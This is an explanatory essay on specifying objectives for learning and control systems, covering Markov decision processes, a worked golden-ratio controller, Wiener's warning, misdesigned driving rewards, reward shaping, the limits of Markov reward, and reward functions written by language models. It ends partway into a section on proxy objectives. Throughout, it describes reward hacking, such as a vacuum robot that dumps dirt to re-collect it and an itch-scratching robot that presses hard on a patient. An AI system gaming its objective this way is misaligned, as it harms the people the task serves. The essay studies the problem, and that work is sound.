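# Specifying what an automated system should optimise

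## What does it mean to give a system an objective?

An autopilot, a route planner for delivery vans and a program that learns backgammon all search for behaviour that scores well on a measure somebody has supplied. The quantity that the search maximises (or minimises, if lower scores are better) is the system's objective. Researchers have studied this search for decades in control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Where the score comes from and whether it matches what the people concerned care about are separate questions. The value alignment problem is the task of making a system pursue what those people want.

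A designer can write the objective by hand, or record a skilled person doing the task and infer an objective that would explain the person's behaviour. Control engineers call the second method inverse optimal control, and machine-learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning. Both methods use the same few terms, which can be defined using the example of a household robot.

### A vacuum cleaner with eight states

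*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the standard textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes a robot on a floor with two squares, A and B. The robot's possible actions are moving left, moving right, sucking up dirt and doing nothing. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. In this example, it consists of which square the robot is on and whether each square is dirty, so there are eight states. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. For instance, sucking leaves the current square clean, and a more realistic version would give clean squares a small chance of becoming dirty again.

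A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. One simple policy for this robot is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the chapter proposes one point for every clean square at each step, over a life of 1,000 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards over the run. If both squares start dirty, the simple policy earns 1 point on each of the first two steps and 2 points on each of the other 998, for a return of 1,998.

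The reward function determines whether the robot's policy is good. Once the floor is clean, the robot keeps moving back and forth for no purpose. If each move loses a point, its return drops to 1,000, while a robot that stops when the floor is clean gets 1,997.

Many tasks have no fixed end, so the plain sum of rewards can grow without limit. The usual remedy is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, two points per step forever are worth 200 in total. The discount factor is part of the objective. A designer who sets it to 0.5, for example, has decided that a clean floor ten steps from now is worth about a thousandth of a clean floor now.

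A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a transition rule, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier.

Reward is easy to confuse with value, which is the return a system can expect from a state if it acts as well as possible from then on. Russell illustrates the difference with backgammon in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The reward is zero until the last move, when it becomes a number between −192 and +192, so it can be defined in a line or two. The value of a mid-game position is an average over all future dice rolls, and no short formula gives it. The two are connected by the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average discounted value of the best action in the next state.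 Solving this equation gives the best policy, which is to always take the highest-valued action.

Defining an objective as a sum of rewards assumes something about what people want. Russell traces this assumption to the economists' idea of stationary preferences, under which the value of a sequence of states is a sum of the rewards at each step. Smelling a rose, for example, is pleasant, but not a hundred times in a row. For a sum of rewards to capture that, the state has to include a count of the roses already smelled.

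Different fields developed this framework separately and use different words for it. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) treats reinforcement learning as optimal control of a system whose transition rule is unknown, and notes that the two research communities have remained almost entirely separate. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists the names for the score of a whole run: return in reinforcement learning, cost (with the sign reversed) in control theory, utility in utility theory, and fitness in evolutionary algorithms.

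| | Reinforcement learning | Control theory | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation | state, s | state, x | state variable |
| What the system chooses | action, a | control input, u | choice or control variable |
| The rule for choosing | policy | control law | decision rule |
| Score for one step | reward | cost (sign reversed) | utility in one period |
| Score for a whole run | return | total cost (sign reversed) | discounted utility |

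The overlap is in methods as well as vocabulary. *Optimal control and the Fibonacci sequence* applies the solution of a problem with one state variable and one control variable to the Brock–Mirman model, in which an economy divides its output between consumption now and capital for later.

### One controller, solved

The simplest control problem worth solving also has one state and one control. Suppose the vacuum robot should run along a straight line and is x centimetres off it. At each step it moves sideways by u, and the error becomes x + u. The penalty for the step is q x² + r u², where q weights the error and r weights the correction. The objective is to minimise the total penalty over an endless run, without discounting.

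Correcting the whole error at once is expensive in movement, and correcting it slowly leaves the robot off the line for longer. To find the best compromise, write the lowest achievable total cost from an error x as p x², for some number p still to find. (Doubling the error and all the corrections multiplies every cost by four, so the total has to grow with x².) Bellman's equation then reads:

p x² = the minimum over u of [ q x² + r u² + p (x + u)² ]

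Setting the derivative of the bracket with respect to u to zero gives r u + p (x + u) = 0. So the best correction is u = −k x, where k = p / (p + r) is the fraction of the error the robot removes at each step. Substituting this into the equation gives p² − q p − q r = 0, whose positive root is p = (q + √(q² + 4 q r)) / 2.

With q = r = 1, p is 1.618 and k is 0.618, so the best rule is u = −0.618x. Starting from 10 centimetres out, this rule shrinks the error to 3.8, then 1.5, then 0.6. The quantity being minimised totals about 162, compared with 200 for removing the whole error in one step and about 167 for halving it at each step.

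The digits are those of the golden ratio. In *A Simple Optimal Control Sequence in Terms of Fibonacci Numbers*, McCausland (1972) solved the same problem with a deadline, working backwards from a final step at which the error must reach zero. With one step left, the controller must remove all the error. With two left, the best fraction of the error to remove is 2/3, with three it is 5/8, and with four it is 13/21. These are ratios of neighbouring Fibonacci numbers, and they approach 0.618 as the number of remaining steps grows.

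For other weights, the rule depends only on the ratio q/r. Multiplying both weights by ten multiplies the total cost by ten but leaves the rule unchanged. *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem* (Byström, Lystad and Nyman, 2010) derives the general case. (LQR stands for linear quadratic regulator, a controller of this family.) For the robot on its line, the paper's limit gives k = (√(ρ² + 4ρ) − ρ) / 2, where ρ = q/r.

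| q/r | Fraction of the error removed per step | Error after three steps, from 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 7.4 cm |
| 0.1 | 0.270 | 3.9 cm |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.56 cm |
| 10 | 0.916 | 0.006 cm |

The robot in every row of this table, from the sluggish one at the top to the twitchy one at the bottom, follows the best possible rule for its own weights, and nothing in the derivation favours one row over another. Choosing a row means deciding how much sideways motion a centimetre of error is worth, which depends on things outside the equation, such as wear on the motor, the furniture, or how much the owner minds a crooked stripe on the carpet. Squaring the error is also a choice, and it makes one error of 4 centimetres as bad as sixteen errors of 1 centimetre.

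Engineering texts are open about this. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the solution for any number of states and controls, and then leave the weights to the designer's understanding of the system and of the performance it should have. Their practical advice is to put larger weights on whatever matters more. *On cost design in applications of optimal control* (2021) describes the weight on effort as a "tuning knob" for trading faster decay of the error against less effort. A knob is useful to someone who already knows roughly how the machine should behave. It is less help to someone who hoped that the optimisation would settle that question. (The formula also runs in reverse, from an observed rule back to the weights, and that is the inverse problem in miniature.)

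### Wiener's warning and the dirt that came back

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, saw the difficulty early, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He had in mind machines that learn, such as the draughts-playing programs of the day, which could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He wrote that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire ...".

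Later authors often quote a shortened version that leaves out Wiener's reason why nobody can interfere, which is that the action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the information to step in before it is over. The full warning therefore has two conditions, a wrong purpose and a correction that comes too late. Wiener's example of a bottle factory depends on both. A factory programmed for maximum production can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He could have switched the factory off at any time, but he had no reason to until the warehouse was full. Wiener also describes a machine that learns to fight from war games. It will learn the rules for winning the games, and if those rules leave out what a country wants, it may win on points in a way that destroys the country.

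Half a century later, Russell applied the argument to his own discipline. He writes that artificial intelligence, economics, statistics, control theory and operations research all study how to achieve objectives, but hardly address which objectives people really want. They assume that somebody has already put in the right one. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls this arrangement the "standard model" and thinks it unlikely that anyone can specify the objective completely and correctly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, calls Wiener's worry the "value alignment problem". It attributes the problem to people, who are prone to misstate their own objectives, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold.

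Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter gives the example of a vacuum robot whose designer rewards it for the amount of dirt it cleans up. Under this reasonable-sounding reward, the robot can do best by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

Rewarding a cleaning robot for the amount of dirt it collects can favour a robot that keeps making the floor dirty again. Suppose a floor has two dirty squares, a dirty square holds one unit of dirt, and the robot can empty dirt from its bag one unit at a time. Over 1,000 steps, a robot that cleans both squares and stops collects 2 units. A robot that stays on the first square, alternately sucking up dirt and emptying it, collects 500, which is the most any policy can collect. If the robots instead earn one point for each clean square at each step, the first scores 1,998 and the second scores 500.

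A designer may choose a worse measure because it is easier to use. In an early edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) imagine an agent that is scored by the weight of dirt it cleans up, and so carries in a load of dirt every morning to have something to clean. They concede that judging how clean a floor is takes more work than weighing the dirt.

The chapter advises scoring the state of the world one wants, not how one thinks the robot should achieve it. This solves the dumping problem but, as the chapter acknowledges, leaves others. A reward that adds up clean squares can't distinguish a robot that does a mediocre job all day from one that cleans furiously between long breaks, if their average cleanliness is the same. The chapter also suggests a possible penalty for electricity and noise but doesn't say how large, so the designer still has to choose a weight, as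 with q/r.

### What people want, what they write down, what the system does

The dirt-dumping robot earns the highest score available, so its behaviour fully matches the objective its designer wrote down. The problem is that the written objective doesn't match the designer's wish for a clean floor. A different robot might have the right objective but fall short of it in practice. Suppose its weights are right but its wheels slip, so that each correction moves it only four-fifths as far as it should. It then removes 49 per cent of the error per step, while the best rule removes 62 per cent.

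Hadfield-Menell and colleagues almost entirely set aside this second kind of failure. They argue that an employee may neglect the employer's interests because of their own desires, whereas misalignment in an artificial system comes entirely from missing information, since people could program in the correct reward function if they could state it. This is right for the controller on its line, because the best rule follows from the weights by algebra. It is less reliable for a system that learns by trial and error, because training can stop short of the best policy or produce one that does well only in situations like those in training.

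Still, the two gaps call for different remedies. An engineer can measure how far a system falls short of its written objective, and better motors or longer training may close that gap. Nobody can calculate the gap between the objective and the wish behind it, because nobody has written the wish down. Often there is more than one wish. Russell, replying to an article in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, said that no one he knew in the field believed in "a single universal set of human 'values'" to install in a machine. This second gap is the subject here, and a better optimiser does nothing to narrow it. A weak optimiser rewarded for collecting dirt might never discover that it can dump the dirt and collect it again, and would leave the floor clean.

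## Why is it hard to write the right objective down?

Cleaning a floor well involves only a few considerations, but driving a car well involves many, and Knox and colleagues use driving to separate the difficulties of writing a reward function. Somebody has to list everything that matters about a drive, decide how much of one good thing to give up for another, and settle whose opinion on those trade-offs counts. Learning adds another difficulty, because a program that begins by acting at random may never succeed by luck. Designers therefore add hints to the reward function, but these can change the task.

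### What to count, at what price, and for whom

A weighted sum for driving would include progress toward the destination, time, collisions, obedience to traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. Leaving an item out sets its weight to zero. A car rewarded only for progress will accelerate and brake hard, because the passengers' discomfort doesn't reduce its reward. Counting something twice also distorts the sum. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair bills both cover damage to the car, but a designer can't fix this by deleting one of them. Without the collision penalty, the sum would leave out injuries to pedestrians, and without the repair penalty it would leave out ordinary wear.

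Official measures are no substitute for the full list. California requires companies testing driverless cars to report miles per disengagement, where a disengagement means that the system switches off or the safety driver takes over. As Knox and colleagues point out, this covers only distance and one kind of undesirable event. The measure can also get worse when safety improves. A nervous safety driver who takes over early lowers the miles per disengagement but raises the miles per collision.

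Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest building the list of what people want by asking why. People asked about a good route tend to mention avoiding tolls and traffic. Asking why each matters leads to money and time, which are closer to what they want. The designer then needs a way to measure each item. A clock measures time well enough. For collisions, the paper's example is peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), which registers both a crash and the hard braking that prevents one.

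The next difficulty is choosing the weights. A robot in a kitchen might scuff a wall or drop a clean fork, and few people could say how much weight either should get. As with the controller's q and r, only the ratios matter, so a list of eight attributes needs seven of them. Shi and Knox propose finding these ratios by asking a person "would you rather" questions about imaginary outcomes, each chosen so that the answer rules out about half of the remaining possible weights. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of attributes. The method assumes that the person answers consistently and that a weighted sum can express their preferences, and it can't recover an attribute that nobody listed.

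The person answering may also be the wrong person to ask, or only one of many whose answers matter. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses a simulated insulin pump with two reward functions, one that puts the patient's health risks first and one that puts the cost of treatment and the risk of death first. A patient could defend the first and an insurer the second, and no calculation can settle which to use. For cars, the people with a stake include passengers, pedestrians, other drivers, manufacturers and regulators, and the weight each should get may change when the car enters a region with different driving customs. Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure how well a reward function fits such people's interests, and found none.

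### One collision every 25 kilometres

A rough check of the objective is still possible, because some comparisons are easy. Suppose one car reaches its destination, another drives well until it crashes halfway there, and a third never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would rank the parked car above the crashed one.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 of them closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. Nine of the 10 reward functions allowed a comparison between crashing and staying parked, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher score. Designers can cause this without meaning to. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 for a collision. Crashing halfway through a 10-kilometre trip earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, and staying parked earns 0.

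The other two reward functions put the drives in the right order, so the test needs a second stage. If a successful trip is better than staying parked, and staying parked is better than a crash, then at some level of risk, setting out is exactly as good as staying put. Suppose success on a 10-kilometre trip scores +10, a crash scores −20 and staying parked scores 0. With p as the probability of success, the break-even point is where

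10p − 20(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 2/3, or two successful trips for every crash. The two successful trips cover 20 kilometres and the crash happens 5 kilometres into its trip, so under this reward function a car breaks even at one collision every 25 kilometres. A car that crashes slightly less often than that scores better by driving than by staying at home.

Setting weights by feel is unreliable because a penalty can look serious, as −20 does next to +10, and still be far too small. If the penalty is C points instead of 20, the same calculation gives one collision every C + 5 kilometres. A designer who would tolerate one collision per 100,000 kilometres therefore needs a penalty of about 100,000 points, compared with 10 points for arriving.

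None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. This benchmark is approximate, because Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk teenager's collision rate by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. One of the nine also came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. But even the strictest of the nine allowed a collision rate 2,000 times the drunk teenager's, which is too large a gap to be explained by any plausible error in the estimate.

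Light penalties can help a system learn. If each crash loses 100,000 points, a learner that still drives badly may score best by not driving at all, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they would instead start from a policy that can already drive, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the learner gets better. The reward function defines good driving, and that definition shouldn't depend on the learner's current skill.

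### Hints that change the task

The penalty problem is one case of a wider conflict between rewarding exactly what we want and giving the system enough feedback to learn. For many tasks, the most accurate reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, but an untrained system may act for a very long time without receiving a 1. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

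Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) give two examples of objectives that reward the wrong behaviour. In one, a program learns to ride a bicycle to a distant goal and earns extra reward for staying balanced. If turning toward the goal risks a fall, it can do best by riding in circles and collecting the balance reward forever. In the other, a football robot earns extra reward for getting the ball, and repeated touches earn it more than scoring a goal.

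Shaping is common even where safety matters. Of the 19 driving papers, 13 clearly used it and another two arguably did. They rewarded cars for keeping to the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles, staying in the same lane or steering straight. These behaviours are usually sensible, but not always. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 papers closely, and none of the eight stated which part of its reward was the real objective and which part was shaping. The racing-game researchers did report that their cars missed the best racing line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

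Like lane-keeping, saving fuel can lead a car to give up some other good, such as speed. But the owner wants to save fuel, so giving up a little speed for it can make the whole drive better. Nobody wants lane-keeping for its own sake, so a car that gives up something valuable for it makes the drive worse.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which hints are safe. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state, usually higher for states nearer the goal. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

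γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. It gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves back down. To see why this can't change the best policy, add up the hints over a whole run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next. In an endless run everything disappears except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run began. Every policy that starts from the same state gets the same total from the hints, so the ranking of policies stays as it was. (In a run that ends, a term for the final state is left over, and the designer removes it by giving final states a potential of zero.)

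A small example shows the cancellation. A robot is two steps from its goal, the discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal. If the robot walks straight there, it gets a hint of 1.1 for the first step and 1 for the second, which discounting reduces to 0.9, for a total of 2. If it instead steps forward and back forever, its hints alternate between 1.1 and −0.8, and their discounted sum is also exactly 2. Pacing therefore earns the robot no more in hints than walking to the goal, and it misses the reward for arriving.

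An ad hoc hint might give 1 point for every step toward the goal, with no penalty for stepping away. Walking straight to the goal then earns 1.9 points from the hints, while pacing back and forth earns about 5.3. Unless reaching the goal is worth more than about 3.7 points, the system does best by pacing forever.

The theorem also has a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any change that doesn't take the potential form can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of shaping to hints of this other kind, and gave recipes for potentials based on distance or on subgoals. (The same freedom to add a potential makes it harder to infer rewards from behaviour, a matter for later.)

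Safe hints don't necessarily help. The ideal potential would be the value of each state, since the best action would then be obvious right away, but a designer who knew those values wouldn't need a learner. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared the two styles of shaping on a humanoid robot and found that potentials sped up learning only marginally. However, changing their scale affected the result much less than with the other style, which is useful when nobody knows the right scale.

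### Goals that no reward function fits

The right reward function can be hard to find, and for some goals none exists. Textbooks often assume that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step, an idea called the reward hypothesis. Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested this idea in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) for ordinary rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

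Suppose a floor-polishing robot alternates between two squares, A and B, whatever it does. On each square it can use the soft brush or the hard brush. The owner doesn't mind which, as long as both squares get the same finish. There are four policies, and the two that use the same brush on both squares are acceptable.

Write A-soft for the reward for using the soft brush on A, and so on. Over one visit to each square, the policies earn:

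| Policy | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Soft on both | A-soft + B-soft | Yes |
| Hard on both | A-hard + B-hard | Yes |
| Soft on A, hard on B | A-soft + B-hard | No |
| Hard on A, soft on B | A-hard + B-soft | No |

The combined total of the two acceptable policies equals that of the two unacceptable ones, because both contain the same four rewards. The acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones, since that would make their combined total larger. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies all the rewards on a given square by the same factor. In Abel and colleagues' mirror-image example, the task is to use each action in exactly one of two states.

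*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a set of policies can be the complete set of best policies for some reward function only if it can be described by listing the permitted actions in each state and allowing every combination of them. "Always go in the same direction" fails because north and east are both permitted in every state, so a policy that mixes them counts as equally good. "Play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" also fails, because a reward function that makes all three moves best makes playing rock every time just as good.

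How much this matters depends on what the designer may change. A reward function can capture what the floor polisher's owner wants if the robot's state includes the brush it used last, because the robot can then earn a point whenever it uses the same brush again. Counting the roses already smelled works the same way. But each added piece of memory multiplies the number of states, and a state that records the entire past is too large to learn from.

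Inexpressible goals also arise outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, by picking sets of acceptable policies and checking whether any reward function made exactly those policies best. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no such reward function, and the share without one rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks may be odder than the ones people set, so these shares are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice. Some of the tasks become expressible under a looser standard, which requires only that every acceptable policy rank above every unacceptable one. If the owner forbids only using the hard brush on both squares, no reward function makes the other three policies exactly equal and best, but a slightly lower reward for the hard brush puts all three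 above the forbidden one.

Bowling and colleagues approached the matter from the other side in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), and identified when a reward function does suffice. A person's preferences must meet five conditions. The first four are those of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for choices under risk:

- The person can compare any two prospects.
- The comparisons never run in a circle.
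- Mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change their order.
- For any three prospects in order, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. (The collision test relied on this.)

The fifth condition is that putting the same first step before two possible futures must shrink the difference in their worth by a fixed factor, the discount for that step, so it can't reverse their order. Some reward function ranks everything as the person does if and only if all five conditions hold.

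The two sets of results agree. The preferences of the floor polisher's owner violate the fifth condition, because whether soft or hard is better on square B depends on what the robot did on square A. Preferring an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors to any one of the three violates the third condition.

Even when a suitable reward function exists, someone still has to find its values. Abel and colleagues give an efficient procedure for finding them or determining that none exist. It requires a full model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, and even the eight-state vacuum robot, with its four actions, has 65,536 policies to consider. The model also has to be of the right environment. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both.

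### How experts do it

In practice, people design reward functions by trial and error. They write one, train a policy, watch what it does, adjust the numbers and try again. All eight of the driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

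They tested the effects of this in a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent on a grid of 16 squares has 200 steps and should spend as few of them hungry as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can't eat while thirsty, and at every step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function is only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. It's easy to write a correct one, which gives 1 point whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise.

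Thirty experts tried to train the best agent they could by choosing a learning algorithm, its settings and the four numbers that defined the reward function. Fifty-three per cent wrote a reward function that failed to encode the task, because the best policy under it differed significantly from what they intended. Sixty-eight per cent overfitted, choosing numbers that suited their own algorithm or settings but did worse than some alternative across others.

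Booth and colleagues attribute the first failure to a misunderstanding of how the algorithm uses the grades. Experts tended to grade each situation by how good it was, while the algorithm adds the grades up over time. Suppose someone awards 1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.9 when it is only thirsty, 0.8 when it is only hungry, and −1 when it is both. These grades rank the situations sensibly. But if food and water are in opposite corners, an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking averages about 0.6 per step. One that goes for food has to walk back hungry and thirsty every time, and by a rough count averages no more than about 0.4, so the best policy under these grades is to stay at the water and go hungry.

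Overfitting is less visible, because the trained agent may perform well. In separate experiments on the same game, Booth and colleagues tested thousands of reward functions with different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms. The ranking of reward functions under one set-up was largely uncorrelated with their ranking under another. A reward function tuned over weeks may therefore suit one algorithm without describing the task well. If so, researchers who use it to compare algorithms give that one an unfair advantage.

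Knox and colleagues consider it legitimate to change the reward when watching a robot teaches its designer something about the task, for example that nobody had thought about noise. They object when a designer changes the definition of success because the learner is having trouble reaching it.

### Checking a reward function against a ranking

The collision test checks a reward function without training anything. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of check into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. It compares a person's ranking of a set of recorded runs (trajectories), or of gambles between runs, with the ranking of the same set by expected return under the reward function. When neither ranking has ties, the coefficient is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree,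 all divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Potential-based hints don't affect it as long as the runs being compared start from the same state, or from the same distribution of starting states.

The example is again a car. A successful trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. The fourth option is a drive with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash, so its expected return is 4. The reward function therefore ranks this drive above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

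In the accompanying study, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, with a ranking of 12 runs to guide them. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time. When they also saw the coefficient, they did so 93 per cent of the time and reported less mental effort. The ranking was based on the game's own score instead of a human expert's judgement, so it had none of the hesitations or contradictions a real expert might bring. The study also didn't count the time needed to produce the ranking.

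Choosing between two finished reward functions is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down between two flags. All of them could see how their current weights scored pairs of recorded landings that an expert had compared. Six also saw the coefficient, which measures how closely the rankings produced by the weights match the expert's. Agents trained on those six people's final weights landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the other five.

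The groups had five and six people, so each figure has a large standard error of about 20 percentage points, and the result only just passes the usual test of significance. The work was still laborious with the coefficient. People who had it changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for people without it.

The coefficient also gives every disagreement the same weight. In the car example, the rankings differ on only one pair, but that pair concerns whether a car with a one-in-ten chance of crashing should set out at all. If the coefficient rose from 0.67 to 0.9 on a longer list of runs, the designer could still have that pair wrong. The coefficient also covers only the kinds of behaviour in the sample, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing runs that differ as much as possible.

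### Reward functions written by language models

A language model could do the tedious adjustment that writing reward functions requires. The simplest approach is to describe the task and ask the model for the code. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemini 3 on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, and used the trajectory alignment coefficient to compare the results with known target reward functions. They even supplied descriptions that a second model had written from the target functions' code, which no real client could do.

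The results varied widely. The model reproduced the target's ranking perfectly for one of the traffic objectives, but the coefficient was only 0.21 for the insulin objective that puts health first. Fitting the weights to a model's judgements worked better. The model first drew up a short list of attributes, then judged pairs of imaginary outcomes using the same description. This raised the insulin coefficient to 0.84, although the coefficient for the other traffic objective reached only 0.20. Even for a language model, comparing two outcomes often seems easier than stating the weights outright.

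Other systems let the model learn from its attempts. The best known, Eureka, gives a language model the task description and usually the source code of the simulated environment. The model writes several reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains a policy on each, then returns the best reward function to the model with statistics on how its parts behaved during training. In one round on a button-pressing task, the best of eight reward functions produced a robot that succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Reward functions from such systems typically score far above human-written ones.

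*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing these systems. It breaks 14 published methods into interchangeable parts, so that researchers can run them with the same training budget and swap one part at a time. The tests use four collections of simulated robot tasks, each task with a reference reward function hidden from the language model. Six existing methods were surprisingly close in performance. Of 30 design choices, only four clearly helped, including summarising the feedback and keeping the best version of a policy rather than the last. The paper also combines a few simple choices into two new methods, which beat all six on average.

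They then asked whether a high benchmark score meant the robot had done what people wanted. Two of them watched recordings and rated each for completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did it the way they expected). The table gives the correlation between their ratings and the benchmark's scores, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Collection | Tasks | Completion | Naturalness |
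|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Arm moves objects | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| MuJoCo | Simple bodies move about | 0.57 | not rated |
| Assistax | Robot cares for a patient | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| HumanoidBench | Humanoid walks, crawls and so on | 0.26 | not reported |

Two raters are very few, and both had worked on the benchmark. They agreed well on completion (0.83) but much less on naturalness (0.54), so the naturalness figures are especially uncertain. The humanoid results depend less on fine judgement. Nine of the 67 trained policies for walking and crawling earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, and all nine looked wrong, with limbs flailing. To rule out a problem with training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backward and one that rocked in place. These earned about as much, so the fault lay in the reference rewards, which people had written.

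In the Assistax benchmark, a robot tasked with scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The robot scored poorly on a second Assistax measure, designed to reflect the patient's preferences. Some newer methods replace the benchmark's score with a vision model that judges the robot from still images, but contact force is hard to see in a picture. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends also giving these models the relevant measurements, but someone must first work out which measurements matter.

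## What happens when a system optimises an objective that is slightly wrong?

A council has £10 million a year to divide between roads and parks. Let a be the spending on roads and b the spending on parks, in millions, so that a + b = 10. Residents get a benefit of ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra million spent on either one does less good than the one before. The council's planning software scores a budget by ln a alone, because the council has pothole counts but no measurements of the parks. An objective used in place of the intended one is called a proxy objective.

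| Roads, a | Parks, b | Proxy, ln a | True value, ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1.10 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.95 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

As road spending rises from 3 to 5, the proxy and the true value both rise, and anyone checking the software then would conclude that it works. Past 5, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls, slowly at first. At 7 the true value is back to its starting level, and at 9.9 it is about zero. Moving another £90,000 from parks to roads then raises the proxy by less than 0.01 and lowers the true value by 2.3. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for scoring well on a proxy while failing at what it stands for.

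The software would have done little harm if it had given parks a slightly wrong weight. With a weight of 0.9 on ln b instead of 1, it would spend 5.26 on roads, and the true value would drop by only 0.003. A weight of 0.5 would lower the true value by 0.12. The loss becomes serious only when the weight is close to zero, reaching 3.24 at a weight of 0.01.

If the proxy and the true value never differ by more than ε for any policy, the policy that scores best on the proxy has a true value at most 2ε below the best possible. This is because the proxy can be up to ε too high for that policy and up to ε too low for the truly best one. The guarantee requires the error to be small everywhere, including in situations that nobody has checked because only a strong optimiser would reach them. The council's missing term, ln b, is modest for any ordinary budget but falls without limit as b approaches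 zero.

### When an omission is ruinous

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when omissions like the council's lead to unlimited losses. In their model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. A constraint, like the budget, limits how much of everything there can be at once, and raising any attribute uses up some of that limit. The system's proxy rises with each attribute it includes but omits at least one. The system keeps raising its proxy score toward the highest feasible value.

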